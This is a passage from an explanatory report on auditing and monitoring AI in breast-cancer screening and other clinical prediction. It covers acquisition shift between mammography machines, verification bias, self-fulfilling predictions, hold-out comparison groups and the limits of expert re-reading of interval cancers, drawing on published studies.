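A standardised rate is still an average, so opposite changes can cancel out in it. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports an example from New South Wales, Australia. Overall recall barely changed, rising from 58.6 per 1,000 screenings with film to 59.8 with digital images. But recall at first screenings rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000, while recall at later screenings fell from 51.4 to 48.6. The share of first screenings was about the same in both periods, so standardisation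 would not have revealed these changes. An auditor also has to check the rate for each group.

### Where adjustment fails

Standardisation works only for traits in the records. Kelly and colleagues found that NHS sites record ethnicity inconsistently or not at all, so nobody can fully adjust for it. In Aberdeen, the trait that mattered was the machine's software version. An auditor who had only ages, recalls and cancers could not have found it by adjusting for age.

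Recording more traits also leaves fewer women in each group. Five age bands, four levels of breast density, ten levels of deprivation, six ethnic groups and a distinction between first and later screenings make 2,400 combinations. A service that screens 50,000 women a year would have an average of about 21 women in each combination, and many combinations would be empty. It would have only about one screen-detected cancer for every five combinations.

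Nicholl and colleagues show how an empty patient group can reverse a comparison. In their example, one hospital has death rates 20% higher than another's for both adults and the elderly, but it admits no children. The other hospital admits children, many of whom die. Direct standardisation leaves out the missing group, so the worse hospital appears 20% better. Indirect standardisation avoids this problem, but its ratios are not strictly comparable between hospitals. In another example, two hospitals with identical death rates for high-risk and low-risk patients get ratios of 1.05 and 1.12, only because they treat different proportions of each.

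They propose estimating each patient's risk from all the recorded traits, then standardising across about ten levels of risk. They tried this on 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. Two of the eight hospitals that looked worst under ordinary direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. In screening, this method would solve the problem of empty groups, but only if the risk estimate did not depend on the service or the software under review.

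Hospital death rates show how adjusting for differences between patients can mislead. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2009) examined four hospitals in the English West Midlands, whose adjusted death rates ranged from 12% below to 40% above the expected level. The adjustment used each patient's other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. But hospitals differed in how they recorded illnesses and admitted patients. A hospital that records more illnesses makes its patients look sicker, which raises its expected deaths and lowers its adjusted death rate. The study concluded that adjusting for these factors may increase the bias it is supposed to remove.

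An AI's own risk score would be an especially bad variable to adjust for. Suppose an auditor in Aberdeen had grouped the women by Mia's score. Mia recalls everyone above its threshold and nobody below it, both before and after the upgrade. The recall rate within each group would have stayed the same, and the auditor would have attributed the threefold rise in recalls to more high-risk women arriving. Breast density is a safer measure of risk, but not if software calculates it from the same images, because an upgrade could change that result too.

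Some correction methods are designed to use the AI's scores. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues at Kheiron, Imperial College London and several hospitals, 2023) describes a method that matches the scores from a new machine to those from an old one. A woman whose score is higher than 95% of scores from the new machine is given the score that was higher than 95% of those from the old one. About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough, and the method needs no diagnoses. On one unfamiliar make of machine, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from about 130% to 165%.

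But the method assumes that cancer is about equally common in both groups of women. If the new machine serves a clinic with twice as much cancer, matching the scores will flag the same share of women, and some of the additional cancers will fall below the threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against using the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear. They also say it does not replace audits that compare the AI with human assessment.

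*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes software for distinguishing a change in how common a condition is from a change in the images. The method estimates the condition's new frequency and resamples older images to match it. If a second neural network then detects no difference between the old and new images, the method concludes that only the frequency has changed. If the network still detects a difference, the method concludes that the images have changed too. With 1,000 test images, it correctly identified changes in frequency alone about 95% of the time and mixtures of the two about 85% of the time.

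That is impressive, but the mammogram tests used breast density, which has four categories, not cancer. A thousand mammogram images come from 250 women, of whom about two would have cancer, far too few to show whether cancer has become more common. The method also can't show whether the images look different because of new patients or new equipment. A hospital would have to use its records for that, and they cover only the traits someone chose to collect.

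A detectable change may also be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered how two chest X-ray AIs represented images internally without changing any output. A monitor of these internal representations still raised an alarm in all six tests.

### False alarms are easier to notice than misses

In both Aberdeen and London, simple statistics revealed the problem without any expert re-reading a mammogram. Expert review might well have done worse in Aberdeen. A radiologist who examined Mia's flags would have found many false alarms on ordinary-looking images, with nothing to suggest that the machine's software was responsible, whereas the dates on a chart pointed to the cause. This is a good argument for outcome-based monitoring, even though the recall rate is only a proxy for the women's later outcomes.

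In both places, humans read every examination as part of normal screening, and their steady recall rates made a sudden change in the patients an unlikely explanation. If the AI had read alone, the jumps would still have been obvious against its own earlier figures, but without the human recall rates for comparison, other causes would have been harder to rule out.

Human readers are also an imperfect control, because machine settings affect them and the AI differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) analysed 28,278 mammograms. Higher X-ray exposure was associated with lower specificity for a combined AI model but not for radiologists. Stronger breast compression was associated with lower specificity for the radiologists but not for the AI. If a clinic started compressing breasts more firmly, its AI could therefore look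 better compared with the radiologists without having improved.

A more serious limitation is that both shifts were large and caused false alarms. By the formula used earlier, detecting a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 30% takes only about 60 women before the change and 60 after. A shift that makes the AI miss cancers can be much harder to detect.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found that a commercial AI's performance in Switzerland varied considerably with the type of machine. They ran the AI on 22,673 past mammograms from three types of machine and used the same threshold for all of them.

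| Machine | Women flagged by the AI | Screen-detected cancers the AI did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

The women screened on the three machines were similar. After adjustment for age, breast density, first screening, family history and previous breast surgery, the average score on the Philips machines was still about 10 points lower than on the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI had seen too few Philips images in training. A lower threshold for these machines helped only a little, and the AI still failed to flag 8 of the 33 cancers.

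The low figure for Philips is easy to see beside those for the other two machines. In a programme that used only Philips machines, 5.0% would look like a normal recall rate, and far better than 23%. The detection rate would not have revealed the problem quickly either. On the Philips machines, double reading had found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI would have flagged 4.0. The AI would have left a third of the screen-detected cancers unflagged, yet the difference was not statistically significant among 5,764 women. Detecting it reliably would take about 25,000 women on each side of the comparison, or almost nine years of Philips mammograms at the Swiss programme's pace.

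Another product might behave in the opposite way on the same machines. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms, setting the threshold on one group of examinations and applying it to another. A threshold set on Philips images was too strict for GE images, so the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When a threshold set on GE images was applied to Philips images, they detected 11% to 33% more cancers, but false alarms rose by 63% to 442%. The mismatches tested in age and breast density mostly raised false alarms as well as detection, which rose by up to 27%.

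These mismatches are extreme, since a real service would rarely set its threshold entirely on the wrong make of machine. But a hospital would create one if it replaced its Philips machines with GE ones and kept the old threshold. Its false alarms would fall by 39% to 78%, and within weeks the recall rate would make it look as though the new machines had made the AI more accurate.

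## What if the AI's decisions determine which outcomes are seen?

A hospital that changed its machines in this way would also struggle to notice the cancers its AI had started to miss. Women whom an AI flags have further tests, but most of the women it clears do not. An AI that reads alone therefore influences which of its decisions anyone checks. This can make its accuracy figures badly wrong, an error that statisticians call verification bias.

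### Why the untested women matter

Suppose an AI reading alone screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |

The AI catches 60 of the 80 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 75%. But the service has test results only for the 500 women the AI flagged. Every cancer in those results is one the AI caught, so its sensitivity looks like 100%, and it would look the same if the AI had caught only ten. Its specificity looks like 0% instead of the true 95.6%, because every tested woman without cancer was a false alarm.

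Follow-up reveals some of the missed cancers. If 10 of the 20 are diagnosed before the next screening, the service knows of 70 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 86%. The other 10 women can be diagnosed at the next screening only if the AI flags them then. An AI that can't recognise a certain kind of cancer could clear the same woman twice, and the service would learn of her cancer only when it caused symptoms.

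Research on AI errors has the same weakness. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, covers six mammography studies that reported error rates or sensitivity and specificity. Two counted only screen-detected cancers, so if the AI missed a cancer that screening had also missed, that could not count as an AI error.

Verification bias can also work against an AI. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on 249,402 past screenings in southern Denmark. Radiologists had decided which women to recall, and nobody had investigated the women they cleared. If the AI flagged one of those women, the flag counted as a false alarm unless she was diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening or within 24 months.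 The table shows the results when the AI's threshold was set to match the specificity of the first human readers.

| Cancers flagged | AI | First readers |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (1,475) | 78.4% | 84.9% |
| Interval (558) | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| All (2,033) | 62.6% | 63.5% |

The AI looks clearly worse on screen-detected cancers, but human readers had helped to find those cancers. With interval cancers included, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If the AI took over the reading, the bias would favor the AI instead. Cancers that only a radiologist would have noticed would be missing from the early records, so the AI's measured sensitivity for screen-detected cancers would rise from 78% to 100% without any change in the software.

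### The Begg and Greenes correction

If a service has tested at least some of the women the AI cleared, it can estimate how many of the others have cancer. Begg and Greenes published the standard method in 1983. It assumes that cancer is as common among the untested women as among tested women with the same AI result:

corrected sensitivity = *F* ÷ (*F* + *C*)

- *F* = number of women flagged × share of tested flagged women who have cancer
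- *C* = number of women cleared × share of tested cleared women who have cancer

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. With the correction, the estimated number of cancers is 100 × 50/75, or about 67, among patients with abnormal scans (*F*) and 400 × 5/40, or 50, among those with normal scans (*C*). The corrected sensitivity is about 67 out of 117, or 57%.

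The method works only if, among patients with the same test result, those who have the biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who don't. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". It is false for women cleared by breast screening, because those who have further tests are mostly those who have found a lump. Suppose 50 of the 9,500 cleared women in the first example report a lump and 10 of them have cancer. The formula applies this group's 20% cancer rate to all 9,500, which gives 1,900 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 3%, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 86%.

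Such a correction may rest on very little data, as a prostate screening study shows. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed 403 men who each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, prompted by a lesion that a separate computer system had spotted. The basic formula would apply his result to all 221, counting either all of them or none as having cancer. Day and colleagues note that the method's assumption fails when none of the men with negative results are tested further, and they pass on the advice to test a random share of them.

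### The price of testing at random

Random selection makes the assumption true, but it finds few missed cancers. If the service in the first example tested a random 5% of its 9,500 cleared women, it would test 475 and find about one cancer, so the estimate would depend heavily on luck.

| Cancers found among the 475 | Chance | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 75% |
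| 2 | 19% | 60% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 50% or less |

A larger service would have to test about 47,500 cleared women and find about 100 cancers to narrow the estimate to between about 71% and 79%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a similar problem with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. When about 10% of the 5,000 had the definitive test, the corrected measure of accuracy was about as precise as one from a group of 100 people who all had the test.

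Finding no missed cases is especially misleading. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, in which the corrected sensitivity was 100% at very low thresholds for men under 60. This implies that none of the men who scored below those thresholds and had biopsies had cancer. They estimate that about 2,300 men scored that low. A trial that biopsied men regardless of their PSA suggests that well over 100 of those 2,300 had cancer.

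Random testing also exposes healthy people to procedures they don't need. Doctors can't easily take a biopsy from a breast in which they see nothing suspicious, so a screening service might use MRI instead. At the false alarm rate reported for women with extremely dense breasts, 475 scans that found one cancer would also cause about 38 false alarms. The cervix is easier to sample. In a Swiss screening study, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal*, 502 of the 12,508 women with two negative tests still had an examination with a biopsy, which doctors took with a brush if they saw no lesion. For breast screening, having experts re-read a random sample of images would be easier on patients, but the experts' opinions would not establish who had cancer.

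### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A mammography AI is used to find cancer that is already there, and a biopsy can confirm it before treatment starts. When an AI predicts a future event, doctors may prevent it, and then nobody knows whether it would have happened. Computer scientists call this "performative prediction".

In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) imagine an AI that warns hospital staff when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously low. The staff give fluids or drugs, and half an hour later the patient is fine. This outcome doesn't show whether the warning was false or the treatment worked.

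Suppose the AI issues 1,000 warnings, and 400 of the patients would have had an episode without treatment. If treatment prevents 300 of these episodes, only 100 remain, and the measured positive predictive value falls from 40% to 10%. An AI that was right only 10% of the time, combined with a useless treatment, would produce the same figures. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that clinicians may then lose trust in a useful system and stop using it.

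The same problem would affect AI scores that estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer. Following a large group of women shows whether a predicted risk of 3% is right, but only if nobody acts on the prediction. If doctors gave preventive drugs to women with high scores, the scores would look too high. If doctors screened these women more often, they would find more cancers, and the scores could look too low.

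### When a prediction makes itself true

Predictions can also lead doctors to withhold care. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the treatment and dies. When the developers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but none of the similar patients in the new data received it.

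*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) also counts a prediction as self-fulfilling if it changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died even with full treatment might die because doctors stopped treatment after a bad prognosis. The death is then not evidence that the prognosis was right, even though it was.

Such a model can look more accurate while it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.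 Here is the example with invented numbers for 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 | 50 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the gap between the two groups, so the model gets better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The chance that a random survivor had a more favorable prediction than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half, rises from 60% to 70%. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 10 points on this measure, even without unusually strong treatment effects. Their proofs cover only a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no trait and doctors had previously treated everyone or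 no one.

An auditor might instead check whether predicted risks match what happens, which statisticians call calibration. In this example, a prediction of 50% survival for fast-growing tumours would now be too high. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not improved any treatment decision that matters. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how repeated updates could settle on a score that is accurate but leads to too little treatment. A person has a 50% risk of a blood clot without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. An updated score of 30% prompts milder treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%, so the score is accurate even though the person is undertreated.

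In the radiotherapy example, counting survivors would have revealed the harm, because the total fell from 120 to 100. So it is safer to track how patients fare than how often the AI is right. Even then, an auditor needs to know how the patients would have fared without the AI, and other things may have changed since the AI was introduced.

### Six ways to watch a readmission model

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that try to allow for the AI's influence. The example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. It gives one risk if the patient has a follow-up appointment five days after discharge and another if not. A clinician sees the prediction, then decides whether to book the appointment. If clinicians book appointments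 mainly for high-risk patients and the appointments prevent returns, the model's warnings will look less accurate than they are, and its reassurances will look more accurate than they are.

All six methods are versions of the cumulative sum chart used to monitor surgeons. Each pairs one of three criteria with one of two sources of data: ordinary care, or patients whose follow-up partly depends on chance.

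| The chart raises an alarm if | Requirements with data from ordinary care | Requirements with randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of positive or negative predictions falls too low | A preliminary study of clinicians' choices, complete records, and both options in use for every kind of patient | Some chance of each option for every patient |
| The same accuracy falls too low in a chosen subgroup | As above, plus a limit for each subgroup | As above, plus a limit for each subgroup |
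| Predicted risks are too extreme for some group of patients | Complete records | No extra assumptions |

"Complete records" here means records of everything that affects both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. The first two criteria also use weights to adjust for clinicians' choices, much as PRAIM did for radiologists'. But these weights can become very large: if 99% of patients of a certain kind get an appointment, each one who doesn't counts as 100 patients, and a few unusual ones can dominate the result. This problem gets worse when clinicians trust an accurate AI, because they depart from its advice less often.

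Feng and colleagues simulated 4,000 patients and introduced a fault at patient 500. Their 12 scenarios differed in whether the fault changed the true risks by 10 or 20 percentage points, whether it affected everyone or only a subgroup, and whether there were follow-up appointments. They set every chart to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, assuming the chart correctly accounted for clinicians' choices.

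They also tested a simple chart that ignored those choices. It detected the fault fastest when everyone was affected, but partly because the AI's influence had already lowered the AI's apparent accuracy before the fault began. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the six adjusted methods, those that checked for overly extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the fault, especially when it was small or affected few patients. Whether the average or the subgroup chart did better depended on how widespread the fault was and whether the auditor had chosen the right subgroup.

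Randomisation sped up detection when the fault affected patients with appointments, because more of them appeared in the data, but slowed it when the fault affected patients without appointments, who were more common in ordinary care. For this model, Feng and colleagues consider the third criterion with ordinary data a reasonable choice. It needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary study, but its alarms are harder to interpret, and it may react to a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

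The simulation favored the adjusted methods because its clinicians chose treatment based only on the AI's predictions and chance, so the records were complete. A real doctor may book an appointment because a patient looks frail or lives alone, and the records may not show it.

### Recording and adjusting for what clinicians did

A hospital could at least record what the AI predicted, whether the clinician saw it and what treatment followed. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice, because high compliance may explain an apparent fall in accuracy. Staff could fairly object that this adds work and lets managers watch every decision. A hospital can reduce the extra work by using treatment records it already keeps, and limit the monitoring by giving auditors only group figures.

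Even a full record of treatments may not show why doctors chose them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that nobody can say exactly how far a risk score influenced a decision to operate. They add that most UK health services lack the digital systems to record such decisions properly.

Causal adjustment uses these records to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. It doesn't require withholding the AI from any patient, but it could falsely reassure everyone because its assumptions can't be verified from the data. Feng and colleagues (2022) add that continuous monitoring needs those assumptions to hold at all times. The best argument for using it anyway is that when patients can't safely go without the AI, an imperfect adjustment is better than ignoring the AI's influence.

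Newer methods try to find out whether an AI is affecting outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm that runs intervention tests on a fixed number of cases and returns a yes or no. The answer may change, so a hospital would have to repeat the test. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes another method that tries to tell whether a model or something external caused a shift in the data. Neither method would show whether patients were better off.

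### Leaving some patients without the AI

The most reliable way to learn how an AI affects patients is to decide at random whose care will use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, in which some care teams have access to the model and others do not. Auditors then compare the outcomes of all patients in the two groups, whatever the model predicted. The MASAI trial made a similar comparison but randomised individual women rather than care teams.

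Before a randomized trial, nobody knows whether patients do better with the AI or without it, which weakens the objection that chance decides who gets the better care. Introducing the AI everywhere is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. A trial can also give every site the tool eventually. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start using it at different, randomly chosen times. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial of a model for emergency admissions that used this design. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

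A hold-out set, a permanent group of patients treated without the AI, would provide fresh comparisons for each new version. It is harder to defend, because the hospital keeps withholding a tool it already believes works. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, developers would have to update the model on distorted data or let it become outdated, and either could harm everyone. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost of the hold-out approach need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total cost would be about 100 times as high, so the cost per patient would be about a tenth as high. The total cost of a persistently biased model grows in proportion to *N*, so its cost per patient does not fall.

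That argument is about averages, and it doesn't justify letting an identifiable patient come to serious harm. Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. One gives Scottish GPs a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. Withholding these estimates would probably do little immediate harm, so Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be justified. The other model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They think a hold-out group for this model would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent.

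Consent also creates a statistical problem, because volunteers differ from other patients. Leaving out whole hospitals at random would treat everyone in the same hospital alike, but care would depend on where people live, and the chosen hospitals might be unusual.

Breast screening is one of the easier cases. Women in a group screened without AI would get double reading, which is today's standard care, although this becomes harder to defend if the AI proves better. Symptoms reveal interval cancers in both groups, so comparing their rates largely avoids verification bias and doesn't require estimating sensitivity.

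A comparison group screened without AI would still need human readers. If England used AI to screen all other women, a comparison group of about 120,000 women a year would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in interval cancers, assuming the baseline rate matched that of MASAI's double-reading group. Double reading would take 240,000 readings a year, enough for about 60 people to meet the annual minimum for screening readers. A second AI product could read the comparison group's mammograms instead, but the comparison would not reveal a fault that both products shared.

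## What does expert review add, and how reliable is it?

Comparing women screened with and without AI can show that the AI leads to more interval cancers, but not which of those cancers it should have caught. The count includes both cancers that were visible on the earlier mammogram and cancers that were not, so someone has to look at the images again to tell them apart.

### Re-reading mammograms after an interval cancer

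Radiologists who do this usually sort the cancers into three classes, much like the NHS groups described earlier. True negatives don't show on the earlier mammogram, minimal signs are too faint for missing them to count as a mistake, and false negatives are cancers the readers overlooked or misjudged.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, sorted 429 interval cancers from four sites in southern Sweden this way. Two radiologists, with 7 and 47 years of experience, looked first at each woman's screening images and then at those taken at diagnosis, and agreed on a class. They judged 260 cancers (61%) to be true negatives, 113 (26%) to have minimal signs and 56 (13%) to be false negatives. The researchers also ran the screening images through Transpara, a commercial AI whose makers calibrated it to give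 about a tenth of examinations the top score of 10.

| Radiologists' verdict | Interval cancers | AI score of 10 | AI score of 10 and mark in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negative | 260 | 47 | not reported |
| Minimal signs or false negative | 169 | 96 | 83 |
| All | 429 | 143 | not reported |

Outcomes alone show that the AI gave its top score of 10 to a third of the 429 interval cancers. After review, only 83 of the 429 (19%) were both visible to the radiologists and marked in the right place. Even 19% is optimistic, because recalling every woman with a score of 10 would mean recalling a tenth of everyone screened. At a stricter threshold that would recall about 1% of women, the figure was 20 cancers (5%). One of the study's four authors worked for Transpara's maker.

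### What outcome totals can't show

Two women from the Swedish study show why the cause of an interval cancer matters. Reviewers could see no cancer on the screening mammogram of a 56-year-old who was diagnosed sixteen months later with an aggressive 27-millimetre tumour. A 57-year-old had a visible mass that had grown since her previous screening, but the readers had cleared her both times. Fourteen months later the tumour measured 12 centimetres and had spread. She had once had breast reduction surgery, which can distort the tissue and hide a tumour. Both cases count as interval cancers, but better reading could have helped only the second woman, whose tumour the AI had marked correctly. The first might have needed a different kind of scan.

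Expert reading can also catch errors that never affect a patient. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) includes a report from a Birmingham screening service that ran Mia, the AI tested in Aberdeen, silently for eight months. Two people read every mammogram as usual and recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer. Mia would not have recalled 20 of those 78. The human readers had caught all 20, so these near misses did not affect the service's outcomes.

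An AI can also be right for the wrong reason, as the misplaced marks in the study by Kelly and colleagues showed. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI flagged 41.2% of interval cancers at three UK services. However, the team, which included staff of the AI's maker, counted a cancer as flagged if the AI flagged the examination, even if it marked the wrong place. In the NHS study of arbitration described earlier, arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only the wrong place. A misplaced flag may still lead to a diagnosis if the clinic examines the whole breast, but it is poor evidence that the AI can recognise cancer.

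Reviewers may find a fault before it harms anyone. Re-reading a random sample finds few missed cancers, as calculated earlier, but false marks are much more common. In the arbitration study, the AI made about 12 false marks per 100 women without cancer, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 examinations would see about 120. If many of them were on the metal clips that surgeons leave in the breast, the reviewer could notice the pattern in the first week.

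When reviewers know the cause of an error, they can tell people what to change. Radiologists in Oxford looked for women with breast cancer whose tumours had already been visible on a CT scan done for another reason. The radiologists who first read the scans had reported the tumour in 49% of 123 such cases. After the auditors told their colleagues what they had found, the figure rose to 81% of 57 cases in the next round. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. But radiologists could not have learned from a count of late diagnoses that they needed to look at the breasts on chest scans.

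### Outcomes depend on experts too

A biopsy result also depends on skilled people, even though it looks like an objective fact to check a reviewer's opinion against. A clinician decides whether to take a biopsy and where to put the needle. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, then decides whether the cells are cancerous.

In 2021, a worldwide shortage of the usual vacuum-assisted needles forced the breast unit in Gateshead to use ordinary ones for 107 of its 300 biopsies of tiny calcium deposits. Eleven of the ordinary biopsies (about 10%) contained only normal tissue, compared with 2.6% of the vacuum-assisted ones. Staff repeated ten of the eleven with a vacuum-assisted needle, and one of the women turned out to have cancer. If they had accepted her first result, her recall would have been recorded as a false alarm.

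AI may take over some of these steps as well. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 400 recalls led to 90 cancer diagnoses, and another 30 cancers appeared between screenings. If an AI reads the biopsies and wrongly clears 9 of the 90 women, the service records 81 cancers, and the positive predictive value of a recall falls from 22.5% to about 20%. If those nine women develop symptoms before their next screening, cancers diagnosed between screenings rise by 30%, from 30 to 39. An auditor with only these figures would probably blame the mammography AI, although it correctly flagged all nine women. A pathologist could find the biopsy errors in an afternoon by re-reading the nine samples.

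The opposite error, in which the biopsy AI calls harmless cells cancer, is harder to notice because no later event reveals it, as with overdiagnosis. This error raises both the detection rate and the positive predictive value, so the mammography AI looks better than it is.

If AI read both the mammograms and the biopsies, the audit would still have some value, because tissue is new evidence and software that reads it need not make the same mistakes as software that reads X-rays. But the biopsy result would then be another AI output that needs checking. Widespread cancer and death are the outcomes that depend least on interpretation, but they take the longest to appear. A service that wanted faster answers would still need some pathologists to re-read biopsies, even if it no longer needed people to re-read mammograms.

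### Disagreement and hindsight

Expert reviewers often disagree with one another. Most mammograms are clearly normal, so the original human readers at one of the two centres in the arbitration study disagreed about only 3.9% of women. But those disagreements involved more than half of the women whom either reader wanted to recall. A service in Swindon found 132 cancers over five years that only one of its two readers had spotted. In Northern Ireland, readers at one unit discussed 815 disagreements over two years, recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. So if a single expert re-reads the AI's cases, the expert will be wrong about some of the AI's apparent errors.

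Adding reviewers helps, but the result depends on how many must agree. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists in a Norwegian trial re-read 110 negative screenings of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Before they saw the diagnoses, all five cleared 53 of the screenings, and at least one found something suspicious in the other 57. In some of those 57, the radiologist may have flagged a spot other than the cancer. The NHS requires all reviewers to agree, so it would count far fewer than 57 as errors.

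Knowing the diagnosis also affects how reviewers judge images. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, a literature review, describes a pilot study in which radiologists read the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. Those who knew about the cancers called some of the images suspicious more often than those who saw them during routine reading without knowing.

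The choice of method can therefore change the result greatly. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers attributed to reader error ranged from 4% to 40%. England has roughly 6,450 interval cancers a year, so that range would be about 260 to 2,580 cancers. Different patients and equipment may explain part of the range, but a hospital that switched from blind to informed review after buying an AI could easily conclude that the AI had made things worse. A fair comparison would require the same kind of reviewers to judge the AI's cases and the human readers' cases mixed together, without knowing which were which.

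Lång and colleagues suggest that AI could be used to classify interval cancers, since hindsight would not influence it. In their study, the median AI score was 6.7 for true negatives and 9.7 for false negatives, so the AI agreed with the radiologists fairly well. But this would not work for auditing the same AI, because it would give low scores to the cancers it had missed, and the auditor would conclude there had been nothing to find. A different product might do better, as long as it did not tend to miss the same cancers.

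### When the AI detects what reviewers can't see

These problems arise even with cancers that people can see at least some of the time, and an AI that detects signs no reviewer can see is harder to judge. In the Swedish study, 47 of the 260 true negatives (18%) had an AI score of 10, compared with about 10% of ordinary examinations. The AI may have detected real traces of those cancers, or it may have reacted to dense breasts, which were common in this group. Lång and colleagues gave the AI no credit for the 47, because in practice a radiologist would have to agree to recall the woman. That is reasonable for an AI that assists radiologists, but it could underrate one that reads mammograms alone.

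Studies that checked where the AI placed its marks provide better evidence. Moshina and colleagues describe an earlier Norwegian study of 120 interval cancers with a top AI score. The AI marked the correct location of 37 cancers that radiologists classed as true negatives. A reviewer who saw those marks on the day of screening would probably have called all 37 false alarms. Moshina and colleagues' own study was much smaller and used a newer version of the AI and a different kind of mammogram. It found only one such case among 17 top-scoring cancers. It is therefore unclear how often an AI correctly marks a cancer that a reviewer would dismiss as a false alarm.

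The arbitration study gives a rough idea of how well experts can judge such flags. This table shows what the arbitrators did with the AI's flags. The totals are approximate and were calculated from the study's published percentages.

| Women the AI flagged | Number | Flags dismissed by arbitrators |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |
| Cancer found at that screening | about 330 | 13 (4%) |
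| Cancer diagnosed later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |

The arbitrators were very good at recognising cancers that the original screening had found, as expected, since human readers had already spotted them once. But they dismissed the AI's flags on cancers diagnosed later about as often as its flags on healthy women, so they apparently could not tell its early detections from its false alarms.

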